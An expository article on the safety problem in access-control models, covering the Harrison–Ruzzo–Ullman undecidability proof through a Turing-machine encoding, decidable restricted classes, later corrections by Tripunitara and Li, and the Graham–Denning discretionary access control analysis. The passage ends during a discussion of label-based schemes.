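# Can a Right Ever Leak? Undecidable Safety in the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman Model and Decidable Safety in Take-Grant Systems

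## Access matrices and the question whether a right can leak

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines which users and programs may read, change or run which files. In most systems, these rights change while the system runs. For example, the owner of a file may share it with a colleague, or a program may start another program and pass on some of its own rights. The safety problem is to determine whether a series of such changes, each allowed by the rules, can give a right to someone who should never have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, defined the problem formally and proved that no algorithm solves it for every possible set of rules. At about the same time, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a much narrower set of rules, the take-grant model. Denning (1982) reports in *Cryptography and Data Security* that the safety problem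 for this model can be solved in time proportional to the size of the system.

### The designers who asked

Protection was first a practical concern in time-sharing systems, where many people used one computer at once and stored their files on it. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the original aim as preventing one user's malice or error from harming the others, whether by destroying their data, copying it or using up the disk. He added that designers had recently begun to want the same protection between programs. A debugger, for instance, needs all the powers of the program it examines, but that program must not be able to access the debugger's own tables.

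A computer stores the record of who may do what as data. In 1969, in *Dynamic protection structures*, Lampson asked how a system can protect that record and still let people change it. In 1971 he answered with a table that has a row for each "domain" (his word for a context in which a program runs with certain powers) and a column for each object that needs protection. A domain with "owner" access to an object may give any domain any access to that object. A domain without ownership may pass on an access it holds only if that access carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson wanted the flag to stop an "undebugged subordinate domain from wantonly giving away access". He also conceded that his rules did not let a domain keep its subordinate from cooperating with an independent third domain, and he gave cheating on a test as an example. Both remarks concern what other domains might do after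 access has been granted.

Graham and Peter Denning refined the table in *Protection – principles and practice* (1971). They gave each type of object a monitor, hardware or software that refuses any access not listed in the table. According to Dorothy Denning's book, database researchers at Cornell University independently developed much the same table. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman then made the table formal enough to prove theorems about it.

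### The matrix and its commands

In the 1976 model, a *subject* is an active party, such as a user or a process (a running program), and an *object* is anything a subject can act on. Subjects are objects too, because one process may hold rights over another. A *right* is a name, such as read or own. The *access matrix* has a row for every subject and a column for every object, and the cell in row s and column o lists the rights s holds over o. The *state* of the system, called a "configuration" in the 1976 paper, consists of the subjects, the objects and the matrix at one moment.

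A *protection system* consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of *commands*, and only commands change the matrix. A command has a name, some parameters, a condition (which may be empty) and a body. Each test in the condition checks that one right is present in one cell, and the body runs only if every test succeeds. No test can check that a right is absent. The body is a sequence of primitive operations, of which there are six kinds, with no branches, loops or calls to other commands.

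| Operation | What must hold first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | s and o exist | adds r to the cell |
| delete r from (s, o) | s and o exist | removes r, if it is there |
| create subject s | nothing has the name s | adds an empty row and column |
| create object o | nothing has the name o | adds an empty column |
| destroy subject s | s exists | removes its row and column |
| destroy object o | o exists and is no subject | removes its column |

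A command takes effect as a whole, so if one step cannot run, nothing changes. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, compare this to a transaction.

Harrison and colleagues illustrate all this with what may be the simplest way to share files. Two of their commands are these:

```
command CREATE(process, file)
    create object file
    enter own into cell (process, file)
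end

command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own is in cell (owner, file)
    then enter read into cell (friend, file)
end
```

CREATE has no condition, so any process may run it at any time. CONFER_read has counterparts for write and execute, and the REMOVE commands let an owner take those rights back.

Suppose there are two processes, Sam and Joe, with no files and no rights over each other or themselves. Sam creates two files, Code and Data. He then runs CONFER_execute(Sam, Joe, Code) and CONFER_read(Sam, Joe, Data), after which the matrix looks like this:

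| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | – | – | own | own |
| **Joe** | – | – | execute | read |

Sam owns Data but cannot read it, because own and read are separate rights and no command has put read into his cell for Data. One more call, CONFER_read(Sam, Sam, Data), would give him the read right.

### What safety asks

The access matrix shows who may do what now, but very little about who may do what later. Commands add rights in no fixed order. Harrison and colleagues wanted the model to allow this because accesses and changes of privilege are unpredictable in real systems. CREATE makes future rights even harder to predict, since each new file adds cells to the matrix and the model sets no limit on how many can be added.

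The question whether a right can leak has to cover every state that the commands can reach from the present one. In Denning's definition of security, a policy divides all conceivable states into authorized and unauthorized ones, and a system is secure if every state it can reach is authorized.

A short argument is sometimes enough to settle whether someone can gain a right. Joe can never own Code, for example, because CREATE is the only command that enters the own right, and it does so only for a new file. But this argument relies on checking every command that could matter, and it fails if someone adds a command for transferring ownership.

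Harrison and colleagues settled for a minimum standard of safety, under which a user should be able to tell, before giving a right away, whether doing so can lead to the right spreading further, to subjects who should not have it. They gave up the stricter standard that nobody can access a file without the owner's agreement, because owners deliberately give rights away, which makes every system unsafe by that standard.

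Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman say that a command *leaks* a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not hold it immediately before. A state is *unsafe* for the right if some sequence of permitted commands leads from that state to a leak, and *safe* otherwise. Entering a right counts as a leak even if the command deletes it immediately afterward. One of their examples, a command for indirect reading, enters read into a cell and deletes it in the next line, leaving the matrix unchanged. In a real system, the program would copy the data between those two lines.

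Under the literal definition, nearly every system leaks rights, since Sam leaks read as soon as he shares a file. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge this and say that leaks are not necessarily bad. They propose deleting from the matrix the subjects whom the owner trusts, including the owner, and then asking whether the right can still leak among the rest. This remedy is rather crude, because another subject may hold rights over a trusted one and use it as an intermediary without its consent, and deleting the trusted subject hides that route.

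The definition also concerns a right appearing anywhere in the matrix, whereas an owner usually worries about one file. The 1976 paper handles this case by adding two rights. The first marks the file, and an extra command enters the second whenever a subject holds, say, read over a marked object. A leak of the second right then means that a subject still in the matrix can hold read over that file.

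### Alice, the assistant and the helper

In a small office system, Alice has the right to read a payroll file. She uses an assistant program and holds the right *grant* over it, so she can give it any right she has. A helper program holds the right *take* over the assistant, so it can take any right the assistant has.

| | Alice | Assistant | Helper | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | – | grant | – | read |
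| **Assistant** | – | – | – | – |
| **Helper** | – | take | – | – |

Only Alice has an entry in the payroll file's column, so the helper cannot currently read the file. The column alone does not show whether the helper could later gain that right. The question also includes whether Alice would have to do anything for the right to move, and whether any of the three subjects could gain by creating new ones.

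The example also requires a distinction between permission and authority. A subject's *permission* is what it may do directly, as recorded in its row of the matrix. Its *authority* is every effect it can cause, directly or through others.

Sandhu and Samarati, in *Access Control*, write that access control limits both what users can do directly and what programs may do on their behalf. It does not cover all authority, though. In one of Denning's examples, a subject with read access to shared data broadcasts the contents to subjects who have no right to it. She places this case outside access control because it transfers information without transferring a right. If Alice read the payroll figures aloud, for example, the access matrix would not change.

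### Decidable, undecidable and merely slow

An *algorithm* is a finite set of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. A yes-or-no question asked about each case in a family is *decidable* if one algorithm always stops with the right answer for every case, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. If safety is undecidable for a family of protection systems, no single method works for all of them, but each system in a given state is still either safe or unsafe for a right, and someone may well find out which.

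Whether a right can leak is a *semi-decidable* question, meaning that some procedure always confirms a yes but may never stop when the answer is no. One such procedure tries every command in the protection system with every choice of parameters, then every sequence of two commands, then three, and so on. If a leak is possible, this search eventually finds it. If no leak is possible and the system can keep creating subjects, the search may run forever, and someone waiting for the result cannot tell whether the system is safe or its shortest leak is longer than the sequences tried so far.

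For protection systems in general, no procedure can list all the safe ones. As Denning explains, a procedure can list all the unsafe systems. If another could list all the safe ones, running both until a given system appeared in one of the lists would decide whether it was safe. The 1976 theorem rules out any algorithm that decides safety for all systems.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, and slow if the time grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number of steps.

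The class NP, which comes up repeatedly in work on safety, contains the problems in which a yes answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes a long time. For example, finding a short sequence of commands that leaks a right may take a long search, but anyone can check the sequence by running it. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. Harrison and colleagues name the travelling salesperson problem as the best-known case. In its yes-or-no form, the problem is to decide whether a route through a set of cities can stay under a given length.

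PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. There is no limit on time, which may be exponential because the machine can reuse its memory. The *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest in this class, which includes all of NP. Nobody has proved that NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, though Denning notes that many believe PSPACE-complete problems do. If PSPACE is larger than NP, then under a PSPACE-complete version of the safety question, some unsafe systems will also have no short proof that they are unsafe, because even the shortest sequence of steps to the leak is too long to write down.

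## The proof that no algorithm decides safety for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved their theorem by showing how to turn any computer program into a protection system whose commands can leak a particular right if and only if the program eventually finishes. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system could therefore predict, for every program, whether it finishes. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

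### Leaks and unsafe states, formally

In the notation of the 1976 paper, a state is a triple Q = (S, O, P) of subjects, objects and matrix, and Q ⊢* Q′ means that a sequence of zero or more commands turns Q into Q′. A command leaks the right r from Q if, for some choice of parameters, all its tests succeed in Q and one of its operations enters r into a cell that lacked r just before that operation. A state Q0 is unsafe for r if Q0 ⊢* Q for some state Q from which some command leaks r. The inputs to the safety problem are a protection system, a starting state and a right.

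### Turing machines

The programs in the proof are Turing machines, which are simple enough to reason about but can, given enough time, compute anything an ordinary computer can. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each cell holds one symbol from a finite set, and at the start every cell holds the blank symbol, B. A head stands at one cell at a time, beginning at cell 1. The machine is always in one of finitely many *machine states* (different from the states of a protection system), beginning with q0.

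A finite table δ lists the machine's moves. The entry δ(q, X) = (p, Y, R) means that if the machine is in state q and the head reads X, the machine writes Y over X, changes to state p and moves the head one cell to the right. An L in place of R means the head moves one cell to the left. The machine finishes when it enters its final state, qf.

No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever enter qf. Suppose some algorithm H could. Then we could build a machine D that reads the description of any machine, uses H to determine whether that machine would enter qf when run on its own description, and does the opposite. When run on its own description, D would enter qf exactly if H's answer was no, so H cannot exist. The result also holds for the machines here, which start on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

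The construction also needs machines whose head never tries to move left from cell 1. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, converts any other machine by putting a special marker in the leftmost cell and adding a rule that moves the head back to the right whenever it reads the marker.

### The tape as a matrix

Harrison and colleagues use one subject for each tape cell the head has visited, so the matrix is always finite even though the tape is infinite. Every subject is also an object and therefore has a matrix entry where its row and column meet. These diagonal entries hold the contents of the tape.

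| On the Turing machine | In the access matrix |
|---|---|
| cell i | subject si |
| cell i+1 comes after cell i | own is in (si, si+1) |
| cell i holds the symbol X | X is in (si, si) |
| the head is at cell j and the machine is in q | q is in (sj, sj) |
| cell k is the last one visited so far | end is in (sk, sk) |

The rights of the protection system are the tape symbols, the machine states, *own* and *end*. The starting matrix has a single subject s1, which holds q0, B and *end* over itself.

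The chain of own rights records the order of the tape in the matrix, because a command can tell subjects apart only by the rights in their rows and columns. Rothstein gives a variant in which a single subject's row serves as the tape, and his commands refer to the neighbours of object n as n − 1 and n + 1. Commands in the 1976 model cannot do arithmetic on names, so under its rules the variant would need some other way to link each object to the next.

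### The commands

Each entry in δ becomes one or two commands. For a left move, δ(q, X) = (p, Y, L), there is one:

```
command LEFT_qX(s, s')
    if own is in cell (s, s')
       and q is in cell (s', s')
       and X is in cell (s', s')
    then
       delete q from cell (s', s')
       delete X from cell (s', s')
       enter p into cell (s, s)
       enter Y into cell (s', s')
end
```

Here s' is the cell under the head and s is the cell to its left. The command replaces X with Y and moves the machine state one subject back along the chain.

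A right move, δ(q, X) = (p, Y, R), needs two commands, because the head may or may not have visited the next cell before. If it has, this command applies:

```
command RIGHT_qX(s, s')
    if own is in cell (s, s')
       and q is in cell (s, s)
       and X is in cell (s, s)
    then
       delete q from cell (s, s)
       delete X from cell (s, s)
       enter p into cell (s', s')
       enter Y into cell (s, s)
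end
```

If the head is at the last subject in the chain, the command has to create the next one and give it a blank:

```
command NEWCELL_qX(s, s')
    if end is in cell (s, s)
       and q is in cell (s, s)
       and X is in cell (s, s)
    then
       delete q from cell (s, s)
       delete X from cell (s, s)
       create subject s'
       enter B into cell (s', s')
       enter p into cell (s', s')
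       enter Y into cell (s, s)
       delete end from cell (s, s)
       enter end into cell (s', s')
       enter own into cell (s, s')
end
```

Users of this system never have a real choice of command, whereas in most protection systems they can run many different commands at any moment. The starting matrix contains one machine state and one end, and its only subject has one tape symbol. Every command leaves the matrix with exactly one machine state, exactly one end, and exactly one tape symbol per subject. The matrix therefore determines which q and X the next command must test for, and δ has at most one entry for that pair.

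If that entry is a left move, only one subject owns the subject at the head, so the parameters can be filled in only one way. If it is a right move, the subject at the head either owns a next subject, and only RIGHT applies, or holds end, and only NEWCELL applies. NEWCELL can create the new subject under any unused name, but no command tests names, so the choice doesn't affect later steps.

### A trace of two moves

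Take a machine with only two moves:

- δ(q0, B) = (q1, X, R): in q0 on a blank, write X, move right and enter q1.
- δ(q1, B) = (qf, Y, L): in q1 on a blank, write Y, move left and enter qf.

The starting matrix has one cell:

| | s1 |
|---|---|
| **s1** | q0, B, end |

The head is at the last subject, so the only command that applies is NEWCELL for q0 and B, with s1 as s and a new subject s2 as s'. It replaces B with X in the first diagonal cell, creates s2, and moves the machine and the end mark there:

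| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | X | own |
| **s2** | – | q1, B, end |

Now the machine is in q1 and reads a blank, so it must move left. The command LEFT for q1 and B applies with s1 as s and s2 as s', because s1 owns s2:

| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | X, qf | own |
| **s2** | – | Y, end |

The command has entered qf into a cell that did not contain it, which is a leak. The starting state is therefore unsafe for qf. No further command applies, since δ has no entry for qf.

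Any other machine works in the same way. If it ever enters qf, the matching command leaks the right qf. If it never does, no sequence of commands leaks that right, so the starting state is safe for it. An algorithm for safety would thus decide whether any given Turing machine finishes. This completes the proof of Theorem 2 in the 1976 paper, apart from a small slip that Tripunitara and Li noticed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. If q0 and qf are the same, the machine has finished before its first move, but no command runs, so nothing leaks. They repair this by checking for that case first.

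### One system with no algorithm of its own

Harrison and colleagues also show that some protection systems have no safety algorithm, not even one designed around their particular commands. The construction so far gives each Turing machine its own set of commands, so for this result they use a *universal* Turing machine, a single machine that can read a description of any other machine from its tape and imitate it.

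The universal machine has one fixed table δ, so its set of commands is also fixed and only the starting matrix varies. A description of n symbols becomes a chain of n subjects, each with one symbol in its diagonal cell. The first subject's cell also contains q0, and the last subject's cell also contains end. This starting state is unsafe for qf if and only if the imitated machine finishes. No algorithm can determine this for every description, so no algorithm decides safety for every starting state of this one protection system. Allowing a different algorithm for each protection system would not be enough, because no algorithm decides safety for this one.

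Both versions of the proof require the tape to grow. If no command creates subjects or objects, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, and safety becomes decidable, though PSPACE-complete.

### Searching for a leak

Despite the theorem, searching through longer and longer sequences of commands will find a leak if there is one. Each step is finite because a state has finitely many subjects and objects to try as parameters. There are unlimited unused names, but they are interchangeable, so trying a few is enough. For the systems in the proof, the search amounts to running the Turing machine and checking whether it reaches qf.

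No algorithm can compute, from every system's commands and starting matrix, an upper bound on the length of the shortest leak, if a leak exists. With such an algorithm, we could decide safety by searching all command sequences up to that length and then stopping, which is impossible because safety is undecidable.

For example, if we change the second move in the trace above to δ(q1, B) = (q1, Y, R), the machine writes Y forever, NEWCELL adds a subject at every step, and the search never ends. But we can see from the commands that none of them enters qf, so the system is safe for that right. Arguments like this one can prove particular systems safe, but the theorem implies that no fixed set of them, applied mechanically, settles every case.

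Rothstein asks why a system should not check each leak just before it happens. In his modified model, a policy determines for every possible subject, object and right whether the subject may hold that right over the object, and the enter operation runs only if the policy allows it. Since no other operation adds rights, a system that complies with the policy at the start always will. The check prevents forbidden leaks without predicting them, but someone has to supply a policy that covers every subject and object that could ever exist.

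### Six versions of the question

Harrison and colleagues informally describe a leak as the entry of a right into the matrix "where it did not exist before". Tripunitara and Li point out that "before" can mean two things. In the formal definition it means just before the operation, and they call this version of safety *leak-safety*. It could also mean in the starting state, and they call that version *simple-safety*. Either version can apply to a right anywhere in the matrix, a right over one object, or one subject's right over one object.

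| Fixed in advance | Leak-safe if | Simple-safe if |
|---|---|---|
| r | no command can ever leak r | r never appears in a cell that lacked it at the start |
| o and r | no command can ever leak r into o's column | r never appears in a cell of o's column that lacked it at the start |
| s, o and r | no command can ever leak r into cell (s, o) | r never appears in cell (s, o) if that cell lacked it at the start |

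A system that is unsafe in the simple sense is also unsafe in the leak sense, but not the other way round. Suppose the only subject, s, holds r over itself, one command deletes that right, and another enters it again. Regaining r counts as a leak, although s ends up with nothing new. A leak also occurs if a command enters r and then either deletes it or fails at a later operation. Neither case counts under simple-safety, which depends only on the states between commands.

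Tripunitara and Li argue that simple-safety is the more sensible notion and probably the one Harrison and colleagues had in mind. Most later work uses it, a point also made in Purdue University's lecture slides. The 1976 proof for systems whose commands each have a single operation is correct for simple-safety but needs repair for leak-safety. Leak-safety also implies that a subject could use a right it received from a command that later failed and had to be undone. Tripunitara and Li know of no system that works like this.

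The claim about what the 1976 paper intended is less convincing for temporary rights, such as the one in the paper's command for indirect reading. Harrison and colleagues deliberately count these rights, but simple-safety does not. An analyst who prefers simple-safety would have to split such a command in two, so that the temporary right appears in the state between the two commands.

### From a right to a particular file

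To answer the question about one object with a test for a right anywhere in the matrix, Harrison and colleagues add two rights, a marker and a second right that signals a leak. With r' as the marker, placed in the object's diagonal cell, and r'' as the signal, their extra command is:

```
command DUMMY(s, o)
    if r is in cell (s, o)
       and r' is in cell (o, o)
    then enter r'' into cell (o, o)
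end
```

Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this mapping from one question to the other:

- An ordinary file has no row in the matrix, so it has no diagonal cell in which to put the marker.
- The object may not exist yet. Some programs, for example, create their configuration file only if they do not find one.
- If a command destroys the object and another creates it again under the same name, the marker is gone and DUMMY misses any later leak.
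- A command may enter r and delete it again before DUMMY can run.
- If someone holds r over the object from the start, DUMMY enters r'' even though r may never spread any further.

They write that the flaws involving recreated objects, temporary rights and existing holders do not matter under simple-safety. By their own definitions, this seems true only of temporary rights. If Alice can already read the payroll file, DUMMY still enters r'' where it was absent at the start, so the test reports the system unsafe even if nobody else can ever read the file. If a command grants the read right only when it creates a file, someone could gain that right over the payroll file by destroying and recreating it, and DUMMY would miss this because the marker is gone.

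The mapping also runs in the wrong direction to prove undecidability. To prove that a problem is undecidable, one shows that an algorithm for it would solve another problem already known to be undecidable. The mapping instead uses the undecidable question about a right to answer the question about an object, so even a flawless mapping would leave open whether the question about an object is decidable.

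Tripunitara and Li supply the missing direction. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether r can leak into the column of any given object. We could then find out whether r can leak anywhere by running it on each existing object and on one unused name. This is enough because any leak must occur in some column, and all unused names behave alike, so one of them can stand for every object that commands might create later. With n objects at the start, the check takes n + 1 runs. An algorithm for single objects would thus give an algorithm for Theorem 2's problem, but no such algorithm exists.

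For simple-safety, Tripunitara and Li can start from the 1976 proof, because qf is nowhere in the starting matrix and any command that enters it leaves it in place. Asking about one object at a time, and then one subject at a time, again extends the result to the other two versions of simple-safety. One of these asks about one subject, one object and one right, for instance whether the helper can ever read the payroll file. They say several earlier papers had asserted that this question was undecidable, but nobody had proved it. They state no theorem for the corresponding version of leak-safety, though asking about one cell at a time should work there too.

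### Subjects the owner trusts

Harrison and colleagues advise deleting "reliable" subjects before the safety test. Li, Winsborough and Mitchell (2003) object in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* that this does more than stop those subjects from granting rights. Deletion also removes their rows and columns, and with them every command that depends on a right stored there, even if an untrusted subject would run it.

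In the small office system, suppose Alice has already given her assistant the right to read the payroll file, and trusts it not to pass that right on. The helper still holds take over the assistant, and the system includes this command:

```
command TAKE_read(taker, holder, file)
    if take is in cell (taker, holder)
       and read is in cell (holder, file)
    then enter read into cell (taker, file)
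end
```

The helper can run TAKE_read(Helper, Assistant, Payroll file) and gain the read right without any action by the assistant. But if Alice deletes herself and the assistant before the test, the matrix contains only the helper and the payroll file, with no rights, so the test wrongly reports that the system is safe. This is the worse kind of error, because Alice has no reason to look further.

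Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, instead keep trusted subjects in the matrix and exclude only the changes those subjects initiate. A system is then safe if a given subject lacks a given right over a given object in every state the untrusted subjects can bring about. In the example, the helper's command remains available, so the test correctly detects the leak. If Alice had not yet given the assistant the read right, and only she could do so, the same test would classify the system as safe because it excludes her actions.

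This approach requires knowing who initiates each command. In the 1976 model, nothing indicates which of a command's parameters, if any, is the subject that initiates it. Li and Tripunitara make the initiator the first parameter of every command in their formal version of Graham and Denning's rules.

Li and colleagues use a finer method for systems in which many parties issue statements about who belongs to which role. An analyst lists the roles for which nobody may add statements and the roles for which nobody may remove them, so the same party can count as trusted for one role and untrusted for another.

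An analyst can handle trusted subjects by deleting them or by barring them from acting. The two methods are equivalent when there are no trusted subjects, and the Turing machine construction needs none, so safety is undecidable under both.

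## Restricted access-matrix systems where safety can be decided

No algorithm can tell, for every context-free grammar (the usual kind for defining a programming language), whether it is ambiguous. Compiler writers still have a test, LR(k), that shows most of the grammars they use are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues wanted a comparable algorithm for protection, one that decides safety for a class of systems broad enough to include those people want to build. Such a class has to leave out something that the Turing-machine construction needs, or the undecidability proof would apply to it too.

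### One operation per command

A *mono-operational* system has one primitive operation in each command. This rules out NEWCELL, the command that adds a cell to the tape, because it creates a subject, links it to the chain and gives it a symbol, all in one command. If separate commands did these jobs, the later ones could act on a different subject, because the new one has no rights that could be used to identify it.

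Harrison and colleagues use this to limit the length of the shortest sequence that leads to a leak:

- Deletions are unnecessary. No command tests for the absence of a right, so leaving a right, subject or object in place never blocks a later command.
- One new subject is enough. It can stand in for any others and receive the rights that they would have received.
- No command needs to enter a right into a cell that already holds it.

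Apart from one creation, every command that remains adds a right to a cell that lacked it. Suppose the system has g rights and starts with |S| subjects and |O| objects. With one new subject, the matrix has (|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) cells, so the number of commands before the leak is at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1.

Alice's office has three subjects, four objects (including the subjects) and the rights take, grant and read. If every command has a single operation, as TAKE_read does, the bound is 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 61. For 100 subjects, 1,000 objects and five rights, the bound is 505,506.

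Trying every sequence up to that length would take exponential time. Harrison and colleagues suggest dynamic programming as a faster method. A simple version ignores the delete and destroy commands, allows one creation, and repeatedly runs the enter commands with every choice of parameters until a full pass adds no rights. In Alice's office, with one new subject, a command with three parameters has 5³ = 125 possible calls in each pass, and at most 60 passes can add rights. For any fixed set of commands, the running time is polynomial in the size of the matrix.

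The number of parameters appears in the exponent, so the problem becomes harder if the commands are part of the input. Harrison and colleagues show that it is then NP-complete, using cliques. A *k-clique* in a graph is a set of k vertices that all have edges to one another, and deciding whether a graph contains one is a known NP-complete problem. To turn it into a safety problem, they make each vertex a subject, mark each pair of connected vertices in the matrix, and write one command that looks for a clique. For k = 3, the command could be:

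```
command CLIQUE(x, y, z)
    if edge is in cell (x, y)
       and edge is in cell (y, z)
       and edge is in cell (x, z)
    then enter r into cell (x, x)
end
```

The right r can leak if and only if the graph has a 3-clique. For k = 10, a graph of 100 vertices has about 17 trillion sets of ten vertices to consider. The problem is in NP because the bound guarantees that every unsafe system has a short leaking sequence. Harrison and colleagues think it unlikely that every safe system has a similarly short proof of safety.

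Their argument has an error, which Tripunitara and Li found repeated in several textbooks, including Denning's. Under leak-safety, regaining a lost right counts as a leak, so a deletion may be exactly the step that makes the leak possible. Tripunitara and Li repair the proof by dividing the shortest leaking sequences into five cases according to the first create command. If there is none, at most one deletion matters, the one that removes r from the cell where the leak then occurs. In other cases, the sequence may destroy a subject or object and create it again under the same name. This empties its cells, and later commands may have to restore some of the lost rights. The largest of the five bounds is

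g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 2) + g(2|S| + |O| + 2) + 4,

which is 112 for Alice's office instead of 61. The bound is still polynomial, so the problem is still NP-complete.

The class of mono-operational systems is very narrow. It excludes even Sam's simple file sharing, because CREATE both makes a file and enters the own right. Harrison and colleagues considered the class too restricted to model anything interesting, and their attempts to extend the result failed.

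### No new subjects or objects

Without create commands, there is no NEWCELL, so the tape has a fixed length. Safety is then decidable, but the number of possible matrices can be enormous. The matrix for Alice's office has 12 cells, and each cell can hold any combination of three rights. This gives 2³⁶ possible matrices, about 69 billion, even if nobody destroys a subject or object.

An algorithm doesn't have to store them all. A machine that could guess the right command at every step would need to store only the current matrix and the number of steps so far. A standard result shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Harrison and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete by adapting their construction to Turing machines that use a polynomial amount of tape. All the subjects needed to represent such a machine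 can be in the matrix from the start.

The shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right in such a system can be extremely long. For example, a Turing machine can use 60 tape cells as a binary counter and enter qf only after counting through all 2⁶⁰ values. In the corresponding protection system, only one command applies at each step, so the leak comes after more than 10¹⁸ commands. At a million commands per second, this would take over 36,000 years. Every real computer can hold only so many files, but as Harrison and colleagues point out, this limit does not make the safety question easy.

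### No deletion

In a *monotonic* system, no command deletes a right or destroys a subject or object. Safety is still undecidable for these systems, even if no command tests more than two rights. The Turing machine construction does not prove this, because each move deletes the old symbol and machine state. Purdue University's slides list this result among those in Harrison and Ruzzo's 1978 paper, *Monotonic Protection Systems*.

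Forbidding deletion does not help because the commands can write each stage of the computation on new subjects and leave the earlier stages in place. The two-move machine traced earlier would produce this record:

| | Tape cell 1 | Tape cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | q0, B | B |
| **After move 1** | X | q1, B |
| **After move 2** | qf, X | Y |

Each entry is now the diagonal cell of a separate subject, so the run uses six subjects instead of two. Two rights link them: *beside* leads to the next tape cell at the same stage, and *later* leads to the same tape cell one move later. This command extends the record:

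```
command EXTEND(x, y, x', y')
    if beside is in cell (x, y)
       and later is in cell (x, x')
    then
       create subject y'
       enter beside into cell (x', y')
       enter later into cell (y, y')
end
```

Other commands start each new row and add blanks to the end of the first one. The contents of a subject's diagonal cell depend only on the same tape cell and its neighbours one move earlier. Commands can check these contents two rights at a time, entering an extra right to record each partial result. Running a command twice may create duplicate subjects, but they receive the same contents. The right qf therefore appears if and only if the machine finishes, even though no command deletes anything.

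A *mono-conditional* system allows each command at most one test. This rules out EXTEND, which must find a subject that satisfies two conditions at once. It also prevents a command from testing both the machine state and the symbol under the head. Each right depends on at most one earlier right, which depends on at most one before it, so an analysis only has to follow single chains. According to Purdue University's slides, safety is decidable for monotonic mono-conditional systems. Sam's file sharing qualifies if we leave out the REMOVE commands, since CREATE tests nothing and CONFER_read tests only own. TAKE_read does not qualify, because it makes two tests.

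Tripunitara and Li see little practical use for monotonic systems in themselves, but note that researchers have used them to approximate real ones. If we remove the deletions from a system's commands, any right that could newly appear somewhere in the matrix still can, because no command requires a right to be absent. The simplified system is an *over-approximation* that allows every leak possible in the real system and may allow others. Because of the undecidability result, this simplification alone doesn't guarantee an answer.

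### The Graham–Denning rules

Li and Tripunitara studied one particular set of commands, for *discretionary access control* (DAC), rather than restricting the form of commands. In DAC, users decide who else may access the resources they control. Some researchers had taken the 1976 theorem to mean that safety is undecidable in DAC, but Li and Tripunitara call this a myth. The 1976 model can also describe systems that are not discretionary, such as one whose only command has no condition, so a theorem about the whole model need not hold for DAC.

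They analysed the rules that Graham and Peter Denning proposed with their version of the matrix. Besides ordinary rights such as read, the Graham–Denning scheme has the rights own and control. Each ordinary right also has a version with a copy flag, such as read*.

- The holder of read* over an object can give read or read* to any subject.
- The owner of an object can give any subject an ordinary right over it, with or without the flag.
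- An object's owner can delete other subjects' ordinary rights over it, and a subject's controller can delete that subject's ordinary rights over anything.
- The owner of a file can add further owners, whereas the owner of a subject can only hand over ownership entirely.
- Only a subject's owner can destroy it, and the owner then inherits everything the subject owned.

Every subject has exactly one owner, except a universal subject at the top, which has none. Ownership can never form a cycle. Some of these rules can't be expressed in the 1976 model. For example, when a subject is deleted, the system has to go through everything it owned, and no single command in that model can do that.

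The scheme is still much less flexible than the 1976 model. Nobody can add a command that uses an ordinary right over one object to grant a different right over another, so the scheme cannot encode a Turing machine's transition table.

Li and Tripunitara's algorithm determines whether a subject s can ever obtain a right x over an object o, assuming that trusted subjects initiate no changes. It performs these checks in order and stops at the first that gives an answer:

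1. If the system has no right x, or if x is control and o is not a subject, the answer is safe.
2. If s already holds x or x* over o, the answer is unsafe.
3. If every subject is trusted, the answer is safe.
4. If o does not exist yet, the answer is unsafe, because an untrusted subject could create it and grant x to s.
5. If an untrusted subject holds x* over o, the answer is unsafe.
6. Starting from each owner of o, the algorithm follows the chain to that owner's owner, and so on to the top. If it finds an untrusted subject, the answer is unsafe.
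7. Otherwise, the answer is safe.

Suppose Alice is trusted and owns the payroll file, but Bob, who is untrusted, owns Alice. Bob can destroy Alice in the system, inherit the file and grant the helper the right to read it. The sixth check detects this route. It is the slowest check because there may be as many chains as subjects, and each chain may include every subject. The running time is at most cubic in the size of the input, and Li and Tripunitara suggest that storing the chains could reduce it.

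Li and Tripunitara point out that an algorithm for deciding safety must cover every condition that makes an object unsafe, though one or two, such as an untrusted owner, are easy to find. They prove by induction on the number of state changes that their list of conditions is complete. With fairly small modifications, their algorithm also works for several variants of the scheme from the literature. However, it is not guaranteed to be correct for a system whose designers add their own commands.

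### The dispute over labels

In 2004, Solworth and Sloan proposed a new scheme on the premise that safety is undecidable in DAC generally. As Li and Tripunitara describe it, every object has a label, and for each label and right, the scheme names a group of subjects who hold that right over all objects with the label. Users change these rights by relabelling objects or by changing tags that determine which groups a subject belongs to. Solworth and Sloan claimed it was the first general model with decidable safety that could implement the full range of DAC schemes.

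To test this claim, Li and Tripunitara tried to express a simplified Graham–Denning scheme in which every object must have exactly one owner. With the rights own, read and write, they needed eight tags per object, one for each combination of rights a subject might hold. For example, the tag 010 means that a subject can read the object but cannot write to it and does not own it. Ten rights would require 1,024 tags per object.

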